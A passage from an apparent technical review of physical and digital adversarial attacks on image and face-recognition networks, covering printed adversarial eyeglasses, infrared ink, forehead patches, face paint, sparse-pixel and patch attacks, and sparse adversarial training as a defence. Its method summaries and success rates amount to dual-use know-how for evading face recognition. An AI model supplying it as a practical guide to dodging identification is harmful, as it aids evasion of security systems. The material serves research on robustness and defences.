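The study did not measure whether the glasses were inconspicuous. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that this is subjective and would need a study with human participants, which they left for later. They believed their results strongly suggested that unnoticeable attacks were possible. In their later online study, people judged the patterns made for printing with the 2016 method to be real eyeglass designs 34% of the time, compared with 61% for patterns taken from actual glasses.

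## Later attacks on face recognition that cover part of the face

Nobody has a formula for what makes a pair of glasses look ordinary. Sharif and colleagues tried several rules of thumb, including symmetric and repeating patterns, with limited success. In a study published in final form in 2019, the same four researchers instead had a neural network learn from pictures what glasses look like.

### Frames from a generator network

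The researchers built on the generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture of eyeglass frames. The discriminator rates real and generated pictures on a scale from 0 (generated) to 1 (real), and the generator learns to produce pictures that get high ratings. The real examples came from 8,340 photographs of glasses found online. The researchers transferred the colours and textures to a single frame shape, so only the pattern varied.

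A face-recognition network then joined the pair, with its own parameters left unchanged. If $G(z)$ is the pair of frames made from random numbers $z$, $D$ is the discriminator's rating and $x$ is a photograph of the wearer, the generator minimises

$$\sum_{z} \log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big) \; - \; c \sum_{z} L_F\big(x + G(z)\big)$$

The first sum falls as the frames look more real. $L_F$ rises as the face-recognition network gets closer to the mistake the attacker wants. For dodging, it is the total probability of everyone else minus the wearer's probability, $p$. Since the probabilities sum to 1, this equals $1 - 2p$. For impersonation, it is $2p_t - 1$, where $p_t$ is the target's probability. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two goals, and the researchers gave three quarters of the weight to fooling the network and one quarter to making the frames look real. They also kept training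 short, because longer runs produced frames that no longer looked ordinary.

### Trials with head movement and changing light

Sharif, Bhagavatula and Bauer wore the printed eyeglass frames again, this time to attack four networks. Two used the same feature layers as the 2016 networks, from a design called VGG. The other two used OpenFace, which has 3.7 million parameters compared with VGG's 269 million. Each design had one version that could recognize 10 people and one that could recognize 143. The wearers moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle, which gave about 75 video frames per attack.

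Dodging succeeded in 97% of the video frames on average, compared with 67% for the 2016 method. Impersonation succeeded in about 70%, compared with 31%.

Nearly all the improvement in dodging came from one wearer, Sharif. The older method never worked for him on three of the networks and worked in only 36% of frames on the fourth. For the other two wearers, it averaged 95%, close to the new method's 99%. By 2019, the training photographs included versions of everyone with added glasses, so the lack of other people in glasses cannot fully explain his difficulty.

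The impersonation figure makes the new method look somewhat better than it was. When an attempt failed, the researchers picked another target at random, and they tried 22 targets to get the 12 reported results. The older method seems to have been tested only on the final target in each case, which would put it at a disadvantage. Many of the successes were also uncertain. On average, only about 37% of the frames passed the confidence thresholds the researchers had set for the networks.

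On the VGG networks, each degree the head turned up, down or sideways multiplied the attack's odds of success by 0.94, so a 10-degree turn reduced the odds to a little over half of what they had been. On the OpenFace networks, looking up or down by 10 degrees roughly tripled the odds.

In a separate test, the wearers kept still while the light varied from about 110 to 850 lux, roughly the range from a dim corridor to a bright shop. Dodging succeeded in 96% of frames and impersonation in 61%. The glasses came from a generator trained with a model of how light changes their colours. Without that model, Sharif's average dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%, but the comparison covered only one wearer and four networks, so the difference could be due to chance.

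### Frames for many people and for other networks

A generator can also train on photographs of many people at once, so that its frames work for people it was not trained on. Sharif and colleagues trained generators on 100 of the 143 people and chose sets of ten patterns. At least one of the ten enabled 92% of the remaining people to dodge recognition by the VGG network, and 94% by the OpenFace network. With only five people in training and five patterns, more than half could still dodge recognition. These tests were digital, and the researchers chose the best sets of patterns using the same photographs on which they measured success, so the rates are probably too high.

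Eyeglasses made to fool one network sometimes fooled another. In trials with printed eyeglasses, 44% to 52% of the video frames that dodged a VGG network also dodged the OpenFace network of the same size, while 20% to 28% of those that dodged OpenFace also dodged VGG. An attacker's success with a substitute network therefore depends a good deal on which network they use.

### Whether people noticed

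The researchers showed pictures of frames to 301 people in the United States and asked whether each design was real or computer-generated. Participants marked 61% of the real designs and 47% of the generator's designs as real. Among patterns made for printing, they marked 45% of the generator's and 34% of the 2016 method's as real. The most convincing 14% of the generator's printed designs passed as real at least 60% of the time, about as often as the better half of the real designs. Patterns meant to work for many people passed as real 38% of the time, compared with 52% for those made for one person.

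Participants judged flat pictures of frames, all of the same shape, and knew that some were computer-generated. A guard watching a person walk past has less reason to be suspicious but sees the glasses on a face, so the study gives only a rough idea of how noticeable the glasses would be.

### What plain frames do

Sharif and colleagues trained a generator only to imitate real glasses, and the plain frames it made still caused some dodging on the VGG networks. They suspected that some people's training photographs had never included glasses, so they added generated frames to copies of the training photographs and retrained the networks.

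| Network | Dodging with plain frames, original training | Dodging with plain frames, glasses added in training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | 7.81% | 3% |
| VGG, 143 people | 26.87% | 5% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | – | 14% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | – | 22% |

The OpenFace networks were also vulnerable to plain frames at first, though the study gives no rates. Adding glasses to their training photographs helped only after the researchers also gave the networks an extra layer. The larger network still failed on 22% of faces with plain frames, though it also got about 14% of faces wrong in the ordinary accuracy test.

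All the printed trials used the retrained networks, so plain frames can explain only a small part of the 97% dodging rate. They explain even less of the impersonation, since the networks identified a face in plain frames as a randomly chosen target at most about 1% of the time. The control may underestimate the effect of real glasses in an unfamiliar style, because it used digital pictures with frames from the same source as those added in training.

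### How current systems compare faces

The networks in these trials choose from a fixed list of names. Most current systems instead turn each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare it with stored embeddings. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, trace this approach through FaceNet, SphereFace, ArcFace and AdaFace. All four learn to place photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart. ArcFace requires the gap between people to exceed a set angle, and AdaFace adjusts that requirement to the image quality.

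The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two face embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A system that verifies a claimed identity, such as a phone lock, accepts a face if its similarity to the stored one exceeds a threshold. A system that identifies strangers searches a gallery of stored faces for the most similar one, and may also apply a threshold.

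Suppose a system accepts two photographs as the same person if their similarity score is above 0.4, and photographs of the same person usually score 0.7. To dodge verification, an attacker only has to push that score below 0.4, and scores against other people don't matter. To impersonate a stranger, the attacker might have to raise a score from 0.05 to above 0.4. Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. At a locked door, dodging only keeps the wearer out, but it is useful to someone avoiding a surveillance search.

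Unlike eyeglass frames, dark lenses hide the eyes, and this does affect these scores. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, a 2024 study of AdaFace, found that adding ordinary sunglasses to good photographs lowered the scores for photographs of the same person by about 2.7 standard deviations for women and 2.8 for men. Scores for different people hardly changed. The two groups of scores moved closer together but remained separable, so sunglasses alone would not reliably defeat a system with clear images. A blurred surveillance picture leaves a smaller margin for such a drop.

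### Near-infrared systems

Apple's Face ID and Microsoft's Windows Hello use near-infrared light, which lets a camera capture a face in the dark. Near-infrared images vary less with the lighting and have one channel instead of three, so they might be harder to attack. *Accessorize in the Dark*, by Cohen and Sharif, tested this in 2023 by using printed greyscale eyeglass frames to attack six research networks. Most of the networks compared each infrared image with a gallery of ordinary photographs of about 360 people.

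For impersonation, raising the similarity to the target is not enough, because someone else in the gallery may score even higher. Cohen and Sharif therefore added a penalty for close rivals:

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{c} \max\big(s_c - s_t + 0.2,\ 0\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of people in the gallery, $s_c$ is the similarity to person $c$ and $s_t$ is the similarity to the target. If the target scores 0.50, a person at 0.45 adds 0.15 to the sum and a person at 0.25 adds nothing. With this penalty and another term that lowered the similarity to the wearer, the success rate of digital impersonation rose from 84% to 91%.

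Three people wore the printed frames in a dark room. Dodging succeeded in 98% of the infrared photographs and impersonation in 78%, so infrared imaging gave little protection. In the digital tests, the success rate for impersonation fell as the gallery grew, from 99% with 10 people to 95% with 100 and 91% with the full gallery. The printed trials did not follow this pattern, but each of their rates came from only three wearers with ten photographs each.

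Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, used patches of ink that people cannot see but that look dark to an infrared camera. Their attack needs only the network's scores. It searches for the shapes and positions of four patches with differential evolution, the method behind the one-pixel attack. The researchers compared it with printed glasses and with ink in random places, on volunteers who turned their heads. This table gives the share of video frames in which each one fooled the network:

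| Network | Ink in random places | Printed glasses | Optimised ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeSt | 90.91% | 100% | 95.42% |
| LightCNN | 28.86% | 55.44% | 83.49% |
| LightCNN-DVG | 13.89% | 22.54% | 80.05% |
| LightCNN-Rob | 50.28% | 78.74% | 70.82% |

Almost any dark patches were enough to fool ResNeSt, so optimising their shapes added very little, but on LightCNN-DVG the optimised shapes accounted for most of the attack's success. The optimised ink had the highest average success rate, 82% compared with 64% for the glasses, but the glasses did better on two of the four networks. The comparison may understate how well the glasses can work, because Xie and colleagues designed them from front-facing images, whereas Cohen and Sharif had used photographs in slightly different poses. Both teams tested only research networks, not Face ID or Windows Hello.

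### Patches on the forehead

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, designed a grey patch for the forehead using only similarity scores from ArcFace. Their search starts with a blank patch. At each step, it tries 32 random blurred spots and adds the one that lowers the similarity most. The search needs roughly 10,000 to 20,000 queries, compared with 25 to 134 in the 2016 test on Face++, but the patch is meant to work on anyone.

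They also measured what covering the forehead does by itself, with a plain grey rectangle and with a piece of another person's forehead. The table gives the share of photograph pairs whose similarity fell below the threshold in digital tests:

| Forehead covering | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
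| Optimised patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

On ArcFace, the optimised pattern accounts for nearly all of the effect. On FaceNet, whose scores were not used in the optimisation, the patch had a success rate of 86.4%, but a stranger's forehead with no optimisation reached 68.2%. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore come from FaceNet's sensitivity to any unfamiliar skin texture in that area.

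Ten people then wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. Kaznacheev and colleagues did not report testing printed versions of the two simpler coverings, and they tested no commercial system.

The patch's position mattered as much as its pattern. Trimming the top of the patch made little difference, but removing the strip just above the eyebrows almost eliminated its effect. *On adversarial patches* (2019) had already reported that forehead patches aimed at ArcFace worked better the closer they were to the eyebrows. Eyeglass frames cover the area just below the eyebrows, which may help explain why they work so well.

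### Phone screens

The clearest recent test on a commercial product is *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026), in which the attacker held a phone near the mouth with a pattern displayed on its screen. The researchers designed the patterns on three open models and tried them on a face-recognition camera without knowing how the camera worked. Five volunteers took part.

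The camera failed to identify the volunteer correctly in 48% of trials with one version of the attack and 56% with another. For three earlier attacks shown on the same screen, the rate was 24% to 28%. The version with the 56% rate kept neighbouring colours similar, as the 2016 frames did, although the researchers had expected this to matter less on a screen. With five people, a difference of eight percentage points is too small to show whether keeping the colours similar helped.

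Leonenkova and colleagues say that a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern did not stop the camera from recognising people, but they give no figures. They also tested the attack on Face++, the commercial service from the 2016 study, where it lowered the similarity to 0.755 or 0.777, compared with 0.784 to 0.804 for the earlier attacks. They did not report how often this would have changed the service's decision.

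### Face paint

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, ran the largest of these trials on people. They painted stripes and chevrons on the faces of 20 participants, took 1,120 photographs and tested ten open models. The patterns were the same for everyone and had only a few adjustable features, such as colour, width and angle, so that people could paint them by hand.

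The models classified pairs of photographs as showing the same person or different people. Their average accuracy was 99.5% without paint, 94.9% with a random pattern and 80.2% with the best optimised pattern. Roughly a quarter of the drop of about 19 percentage points came from wearing any paint, and the rest came from the choice of pattern. However, the study painted only one random pattern, and others might have reduced accuracy more or less.

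The models behind these averages differed widely. One version of FaceNet fell to 48.7% with the best pattern, but all three transformer models, a newer kind of network, stayed above 90%, as did two of the older convolutional networks. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, and the researchers took all the pictures of each person on the same day, which made recognition easier than it would be on the street.

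The attack had looked much stronger in digital tests. When the researchers used an image generator to add the same pattern to photographs, average accuracy was 26.2%, about a third of the figure for real painted faces. Results from simulated faces can therefore overstate an attack's strength, even when the pictures look realistic.

Several participants said that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore an optimised pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones use a strict threshold because letting in the wrong person is a serious error. They do not report how many people tried to unlock their phones this way, or whether a random pattern had the same effect.

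### Checks for disguises

Many face recognition systems also check whether someone is presenting a photograph, a video, a mask or some other disguise. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 calls such attempts presentation attacks, and *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) counts adversarial glasses among the tools for them. Near-infrared light can help detect these attacks because printed paper, screens and masks reflect it differently from living skin.

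An impersonator has to get past both the recogniser and the disguise check, so a pattern that fools the recogniser may still fail to open a door. Someone trying to avoid recognition stays unidentified if the disguise check rejects them, but the rejection may alert an operator. None of the trials with infrared glasses, infrared ink, forehead patches or face paint included a separate disguise check, apart from whatever Face ID does. Leonenkova and colleagues also did not test the defences that manufacturers build into their products.

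Other researchers have tested attacks on commercial checks, mainly using objects that follow the shape of the face. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) tested 3D-printed adversarial glasses on five volunteers. The researchers reported that the glasses passed a commercial liveness service more consistently because they barely changed the depth of the face. Wei and colleagues describe another attack, AT3D, whose printed 3D pieces got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. An attack in *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses a reflected image and fooled recognition and disguise checks at the same time on open-source models. Wei and colleagues note that there is still no standard test of such attacks across different sensors, lighting conditions and thresholds.

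## How far the eyeglasses resemble scattered-pixel attacks

Unlike dense attacks, eyeglass frames and scattered-pixel attacks both leave most of the image unchanged and can change the rest a great deal. The frames' inventors tested whether the frames need large changes by limiting how much the colours could change.

### A small area needs large changes

Sharif and colleagues ran this test in 2019 on digital photographs, using the four networks from their second set of printed trials. Each attack started with frames of one solid colour and adjusted them by gradient descent, without the terms for smoothness and printability. The researchers capped the change in each colour value at 0.12 (about 31 steps on the 256-level scale), at 0.47 (about 120 steps), or not at all. Dodging succeeded only if the probability of the wearer's name fell below 0.01, and impersonation only if the target's probability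 exceeded 0.92.

| Network | Dodging, cap 0.12 | Dodging, cap 0.47 | Impersonation, cap 0.12 | Impersonation, cap 0.47 | Impersonation, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | 37% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG, 143 people | 53% | 100% | 3% | 82% | 98% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | 43% | 100% | 13% | 87% | 100% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | 85% | 100% | 11% | 78% | 88% |

A rough estimate with a linear model gives a similar result. If every pixel mattered equally, an attacker confined to 6.5% of the image would have to change each pixel about 15 times as much as one who could change them all. In the 2016 study, attacks on the whole face needed an average change of 1.7 levels per pixel. Fifteen times that is about 26 levels, or 0.10, which is close to the cap that made most attacks fail. The match is only approximate because the 2016 test used a different network and a looser definition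 of success.

The test has two weaknesses. The attack with the tightest cap ran for at most 100 iterations and the others for up to 300, so part of the gap may come from the shorter search. The cap also applied to the change from the solid-coloured frame, not from the bare face, so it limited only the contrast within the pattern, and all three versions could still change the face a great deal. For example, putting a pure yellow frame, with a blue value of 0, over skin with a blue value of 0.6 changes that value by 0.6 before any pattern is added. Since plain frames almost never produce a successful impersonation, the results show that the attack needs a strong pattern as well as a large change.

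An attacker using scattered pixels can make up for smaller changes, to some extent, by changing more pixels. An attacker using eyeglasses can do this only by wearing bigger ones, as Sharif did in 2016 when the standard frames failed. Capping the changes also didn't make the glasses look more ordinary. In the online study, participants judged 30% of the patterns with the 0.47 cap to be real designs, compared with 31% of the uncapped ones.

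### Where the two attacks differ

| | Scattered pixels | Printed eyeglass frames |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of area | Any pixels within the budget | Set by the shape of the glasses |
| Layout | Mostly isolated pixels | One connected shape |
| Images to fool | Usually one | Many photographs of the wearer |
| Where the change happens | In a stored image | On paper, before the camera takes the picture |
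| Pixels in a 224×224 image | Often 20 to 150 | About 3,260 |
| Why people may not object | The object is still easy to recognise | The glasses may pass for an ordinary accessory |

The frames cover 3,260 pixels, about 65 times as many as a budget of 50 allows. Their total change can also be larger. Fifty pixels that each move all three colours across the full range have an L1 size of 150, whereas frames capped at 0.12 can reach 3,260 × 3 × 0.12, or about 1,174. Yet 50 scattered pixels fool ordinary ImageNet networks on most images, while the capped frames usually failed at impersonation. The two results aren't directly comparable, because impersonation requires one particular name with high confidence, but they show that pixel count alone is a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed.

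Sharif and colleagues had to choose among frame shapes that people would wear, so they could not simply pick the most sensitive pixels. They tried six other shapes in digital tests on the two networks trained to recognize 143 people. Three worked about as well as the original, but the overall success rates did not improve.

The connected shape matters most when the image is taken by a camera, because glasses can slip by a few pixels. A single altered pixel that moves by even one position no longer covers its intended position. A 20×20 square that moves three pixels down and three to the right still covers 289 of its original 400 positions, or 72%. If its colours change gradually, most of those positions also keep nearly the same colour.

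The smoothness term used for the printed glasses, total variation, also penalizes isolated pixels. One white pixel on a black background has a total variation of $2 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 3.4. A solid white 20×20 square has a total variation of about 79, which is only 0.2 per changed pixel. Sharif and colleagues included this term partly to avoid sharp contrasts that cameras capture poorly, and scattered-pixel attacks tend to produce such contrasts.

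### Patches and borders

Adversarial patches fall between scattered pixels and eyeglasses. Croce and colleagues describe them as localised changes, often square, that cover a small part of the image but can take any colours. An attacker may design and place a patch for a single image, or design one that has to work on many images and in many positions.

*Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced printed patches of the second kind. An attacker could add one to any scene and photograph it, and the classifier would ignore the other objects and report the class the attacker chose. The paper cites the adversarial glasses as earlier work. *PatchGuard* (2020), which proposes a defence, explains that patches are a practical threat because an attacker can attach one to an object, whereas a conventional dense attack may require changes all over the object.

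Researchers also study "adversarial frames", which are borders added around an image. Like eyeglasses, a border has a fixed position, but it covers only the edge of the picture, while eyeglasses sit across the middle of the face.

Zhong and Liu treat many of these shapes as one family by counting groups of pixels. Their version of Sparse-PGD selects a few positions and applies the same pattern at each. A one-pixel pattern gives the ordinary scattered attack, and a 3×3 pattern gives small patches. The pattern can also be a heart, star or letter. Five separate 3×3 patches count as five groups but change up to 45 pixels. By the same reasoning, eyeglass frames would be one group of about 3,260 pixels at a position set in advance.

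#### The same search with different shapes

Sparse-RS, the random-search attack, can handle all three kinds of area. For a patch, it makes four attempts to recolour part of the patch for every attempt to move it. For a border, it only searches for colours. Croce and colleagues ran all three versions on the same two ImageNet networks, with up to 10,000 queries per image and any wrong label counting as a success:

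| Area the attack could change | Pixels | Success on VGG-16 | Success on ResNet-50 | Median queries (VGG-16, ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 50 | 97.6% | 94.6% | 88, 150 |
| Scattered pixels | 150 | 100% | 100% | 25, 49 |
| Movable 20×20 patch | 400 | 87.8% | 79.5% | 429, 438 |
| Border two pixels wide | 1,776 | 90.2% | 94.0% | 763, 588 |

Fifty scattered pixels did more damage than a patch with eight times as many, even though the attacker could move the patch. They also did slightly more damage than a border with about 35 times as many pixels. Against these networks, being free to choose the pixels helped the attacker more than having a larger area to change.

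However, the failures with the border came from the search method. An attack that used gradients fooled both networks on every image with the same two-pixel border. An attacker who knows the network can therefore succeed without choosing the area, even when it lies at the edge of the picture, provided it is large enough. With the patch, a gradient-based attack succeeded on 98.3% of images for VGG-16 but only 82.2% for ResNet-50. The lower figure suggests that confining changes to a 20×20 patch does limit attacks on ResNet-50, though a better attack might raise it.

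Moving the patch also helped less than one might expect. When Sparse-RS spent nine steps on the position for every step on the colours, its success rate on VGG-16 fell from 87.8% to 76.8%, because it had too few steps left to find a good pattern.

#### Equal numbers of pixels

The areas in the table differ in size as well as shape. In *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) compared different shapes with the same number of pixels. They changed 4, 9 or 16 pixels, either scattered or arranged in a row, column, diagonal or square. They attacked two ordinary ImageNet classifiers and four models that match images with text, using 100 correctly classified images per model. Like the one-pixel attack, their attack used differential evolution.

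Scattered pixels were the most effective arrangement on most of the models. Against CLIP, targeted attacks that changed four scattered pixels succeeded on 50% of images, and those that changed 16 succeeded on 68%. Squares with the same numbers of pixels succeeded on 33% and 50%. AltCLIP, a related model, was slightly more vulnerable to a square at 16 pixels but not at four or nine.

ALIGN was the clear exception. A 4×4 square, covering less than 0.02% of the image, made it mislabel 99% of images. Even squares with random colours and positions worked on 85% of images when the attacker could try 30,000 squares.

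Botocan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the models process images. CLIP divides an image into tiles, and 16 scattered pixels can affect up to 16 of them, while a 4×4 square touches at most four. ALIGN slides small filters, many of them 3×3, across the image, so a compact square can change every pixel a filter covers at one position. They did not test this explanation by altering the models.

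It cannot be the whole explanation, because a scattered-pixel attack can choose 16 neighbouring pixels. The best scattered attack on ALIGN must therefore be at least as strong as the best square. The search for scattered pixels failed to find it, which is understandable because that search had to set 80 numbers, five for each pixel, while the search for a square had to set only 50 (two coordinates and 48 colour values). Restricting the shape can help an attacker with a limited number of queries if the model is sensitive to that shape.

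*Patch-Fool* (2022) tested a mixture of the two layouts on models that divide images into tiles. It spread 250 altered pixels over a few tiles, so the changes looked like specks of noise instead of solid blocks. The attack still reduced accuracy considerably, especially when the same number of pixels were spread over more tiles.

#### One pattern for many images

A pattern for eyeglasses has to work on photographs the attacker has not seen. Croce and colleagues measured how much harder this makes an attack. They designed 50×50 patches on batches of 30 training images, replacing the images and the patch positions after every 10,000 steps. They then placed each patch at 100 random positions on each of 500 images and checked whether the network output the chosen class.

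| Targeted attack | Pixels | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40×40 patch made for one image | 1,600 | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| 50×50 patch for any image | 2,500 | 70.8% | 30.4% |
| Three-pixel border made for one image | 2,652 | 65.7% | 88.0% |
| Six-pixel border for any image | 5,232 | 55.5% | 65.3% |

The patterns meant to work on any image had more pixels but still succeeded less often. Having to work on many images made patches slightly less effective on VGG-16 and much less effective on ResNet-50. Fooling face recognition with eyeglasses was easier in one respect, because the eyeglasses only had to work on one person's face and stayed in nearly the same place.

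The success rate depended heavily on the target, as it did in the eyeglass trials. Patches targeting "digital clock" succeeded 97.0% of the time on VGG-16 and 92.5% on ResNet-50. Those targeting "colobus", a kind of monkey, succeeded 80.1% of the time on VGG-16 and never on ResNet-50. An average over a few targets, whether classes or people, can therefore be far from the rate for any one of them.

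Patches and borders designed with gradients on one of these networks produced the chosen class on the other only 0% to 3.3% of the time. Printed eyeglasses transferred between face-recognition networks much more often, but those trials counted any wrong name as a success, which is far easier to achieve than a chosen name.

### Which conclusions carry over

Both attacks work because large changes to some inputs can outweigh all the others. Results on scattered pixels are therefore good reason to distrust a system tested only against small changes. *Adversarial Patch* likewise warns that defences designed for small perturbations may not withstand larger ones such as patches.

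Fooling a model by changing a few pixels in a stored photograph does not show that a wearable object would work. The attacker may have chosen those pixels for that photograph alone, and they may lie where nobody could wear anything. A slight turn of the head would also change which parts of the face they cover. The evidence for wearable attacks comes from the trials with printed glasses.

The success of the glasses does not show that a face-recognition network is vulnerable to changes in a handful of pixels. A network could still identify a face correctly after changes to any 50 pixels, yet be fooled by a pattern covering 3,260.

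Robustness to scattered pixel changes carries over to connected shapes, but only those with no more pixels. If a network gives the right answer after every possible change to 20 pixels, it also withstands every 4×4 patch, which has 16 pixels, but it may still fail against a 5×5 patch, which has 25. For this guarantee to cover the eyeglasses, a network would have to withstand every change to about 3,260 pixels. The most resistant ImageNet network in the pixel benchmark classified only 14.5% of images correctly when an attack could change 100 pixels.

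Even this limited guarantee requires proof that no 20-pixel change works. If all we know is that a scattered-pixel attack failed, the network may still be vulnerable to a small patch, as the tests on ALIGN show. Resistance to patches is even weaker evidence of resistance to scattered pixels. A network that withstands every 20×20 patch may still be fooled by changes to two pixels at opposite corners of the image, because no such patch can cover both.

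## Defences and what they guarantee

The pixel benchmark included nine CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained against dense attacks. None classified more than 11.8% of images correctly when the GRS attack could change 20 pixels. Networks trained on sparse attacks do several times better, but their scores are only upper limits on their robustness. Existing proofs of robustness cover only small numbers of changed pixels.

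### Training on sparse attacks

Adversarial training uses an attack to find changes to each small batch of training images that increase the network's error, then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its error on the altered images. Because the attack runs for every batch, it has to work in very few steps. Zhong and colleagues found that Sparse-RS was too weak for this when limited to 20 steps. PGD0 was fast enough, but networks trained against it had less than 5% robust accuracy against changes of up to 20 pixels.

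They therefore used 20 steps of Sparse-PGD, the gradient attack with a separate mask, to train two CIFAR-10 networks. One of them, sAT, learns from the altered images alone. The other, sTRADES, uses an existing method called TRADES, which minimises

$$L(x, y) + \beta \, D\big(p(x),\, p(x')\big)$$

Here $L(x, y)$ is the error on the original image, and $p(x)$ and $p(x')$ are the class probabilities the network gives for the original and the altered image. $D$ measures the difference between the two predictions, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that difference. The network learns to classify the original correctly and to give the same answer for the altered image.

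The size of the pixel budget during training made a large difference. Zhong and colleagues trained versions of sTRADES with different budgets and tested all of them at 20 pixels with sparse-AutoAttack:

| Pixel budget in training | Robust accuracy at 20 pixels |
|---|---|
| 20 | 34.0% |
| 40 | 39.7% |
| 80 | 54.5% |
| 120 | 61.7% |
| 160 | 60.2% |
| 200 | 55.5% |

A 20-step attack has little time to find the most sensitive pixels, and a larger budget makes it more likely to include them.

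Picking one of Sparse-PGD's two versions at random for each training batch also helped. Robust accuracy was 61.7% with random choice, but only 41.5% when training always used the projected gradient and 39.4% when it always used the unprojected one. A network trained against only one version can probably adapt to that version's weaknesses.

The next table compares the two networks with the most robust of the nine densely trained ones. The attacks could change 20 pixels, and the last column counts an image as broken if either attack succeeded. The results under attack come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*.

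| Network | Unaltered images | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best densely trained network | 91.8% | 13.7% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| sAT | 84.5% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 56.3% |

An ordinary ResNet-18 classified 93.9% of unaltered images correctly; sTRADES was about four percentage points less accurate and sAT about nine. The two attacks often succeeded on different images. Of the 2,000 images tested on sTRADES, GRS succeeded on 100 where sparse-AutoAttack failed, and sparse-AutoAttack succeeded on 33 where GRS failed. Both networks show gradient masking, so a better search could well lower their measured robust accuracy further.

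Sparse training also worked on larger images. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, an sAT network kept 61.2% robust accuracy when sparse-AutoAttack could change 200 pixels. An ordinary network kept none, and one trained against L1 attacks kept 16.6%. On unaltered images, the sAT network's accuracy was 86.2% and the ordinary network's was 83.0%, but the test used 500 images, so this difference could be due to chance. On photographs of German traffic signs, where the attack could change 600 pixels, an sAT network kept 85.4% and an ordinary network kept 0.3%. Zhong and colleagues ran these tests before GRS existed.

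### Why one-step training collapses

Running 20 attack steps for every batch is slow. On one graphics card, training sAT took more than five hours on CIFAR-10 and about 325 hours on ImageNet-100. For dense attacks, researchers often save time by using a single step. Zhong, Huang and Liu tried this with Sparse-PGD on CIFAR-10 in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025). Robust accuracy at 20 pixels fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

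This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to withstand the weak attack used in training but still fails against stronger ones. One version of the one-step sAT network correctly classified 77.5% of unaltered images and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, so the attack had made the images easier to classify. The attack uses the correct label to choose its changes, so the network may have learned to infer the label from the altered pixels.

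With dense attacks, catastrophic overfitting comes from changes of the wrong size. Researchers can expose it by shrinking the one-step perturbation, because some smaller version will fool the network. Zhong and colleagues scaled the sparse perturbations down to between 10% and 80% of their size. Accuracy never fell below 69.1%, although sparse-AutoAttack fooled the same network on every image. The one-step attack had therefore chosen the wrong pixels, and resizing its changes could not correct that. Several remedies that work for dense training failed or fell short for this reason.

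A larger training budget had helped a lot with 20 steps, but it did not fix the one-step version. With a budget of 120 pixels, the one-step network classified only 32.5% of unaltered images correctly and still had no robust accuracy.

#### A loss that changes abruptly

Zhong and colleagues also found that sparse attacks make the training itself unstable. Training follows the gradient of the error with respect to the network's parameters. After a tiny change in the parameters, the worst perturbation for an image may involve a completely different set of pixels, and the gradient then jumps. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the worst perturbations for two settings of the parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the difference between the two gradients is at most

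$$A\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + B\,\|\delta_1 - \delta_2\| + 4C$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are constants that depend on how smoothly the network's scores vary. The first term vanishes as the two settings approach each other, but the other terms need not.

The middle term can be far larger for sparse attacks. The following table gives the greatest possible L2 distance between two allowed perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image, calculated from the budgets that researchers commonly use in training:

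| Training budget | Greatest distance between two perturbations |
|---|---|
| L2 size of 0.5 | 1.0 |
| L-infinity size of 8/255 | 3.5 |
| L1 size of 24 | 6.9 |
| 120 pixels | 26.8 |

The bound only limits how large the jumps can be, so Zhong and colleagues also measured the curvature of the error for trained networks. The curvature was greater for sparse attacks than for any dense attack they tried, even when the sparse attack could change only one pixel. The original 20-step sAT seems to have avoided the problem partly because its attack stops as soon as the network makes a mistake. Without this early stop, the 20-step version also collapsed.

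#### Smoothing the loss

Zhong and colleagues' remedy has two main parts, the first of which is soft labels. An ordinary label for a cat assigns 1 to "cat" and 0 to every other class, whereas a soft label might assign 0.9 to "cat" and share the rest among the others. They prove that using soft labels does not raise, and may lower, their upper limit on how fast the error can change with the parameters. They take the soft labels from a running average of the network's own earlier predictions.

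The second part mixes the error on the original image with the error on the attacked one:

$$(1 - \alpha)\, L(x) + \alpha \max_{\delta} L(x + \delta)$$

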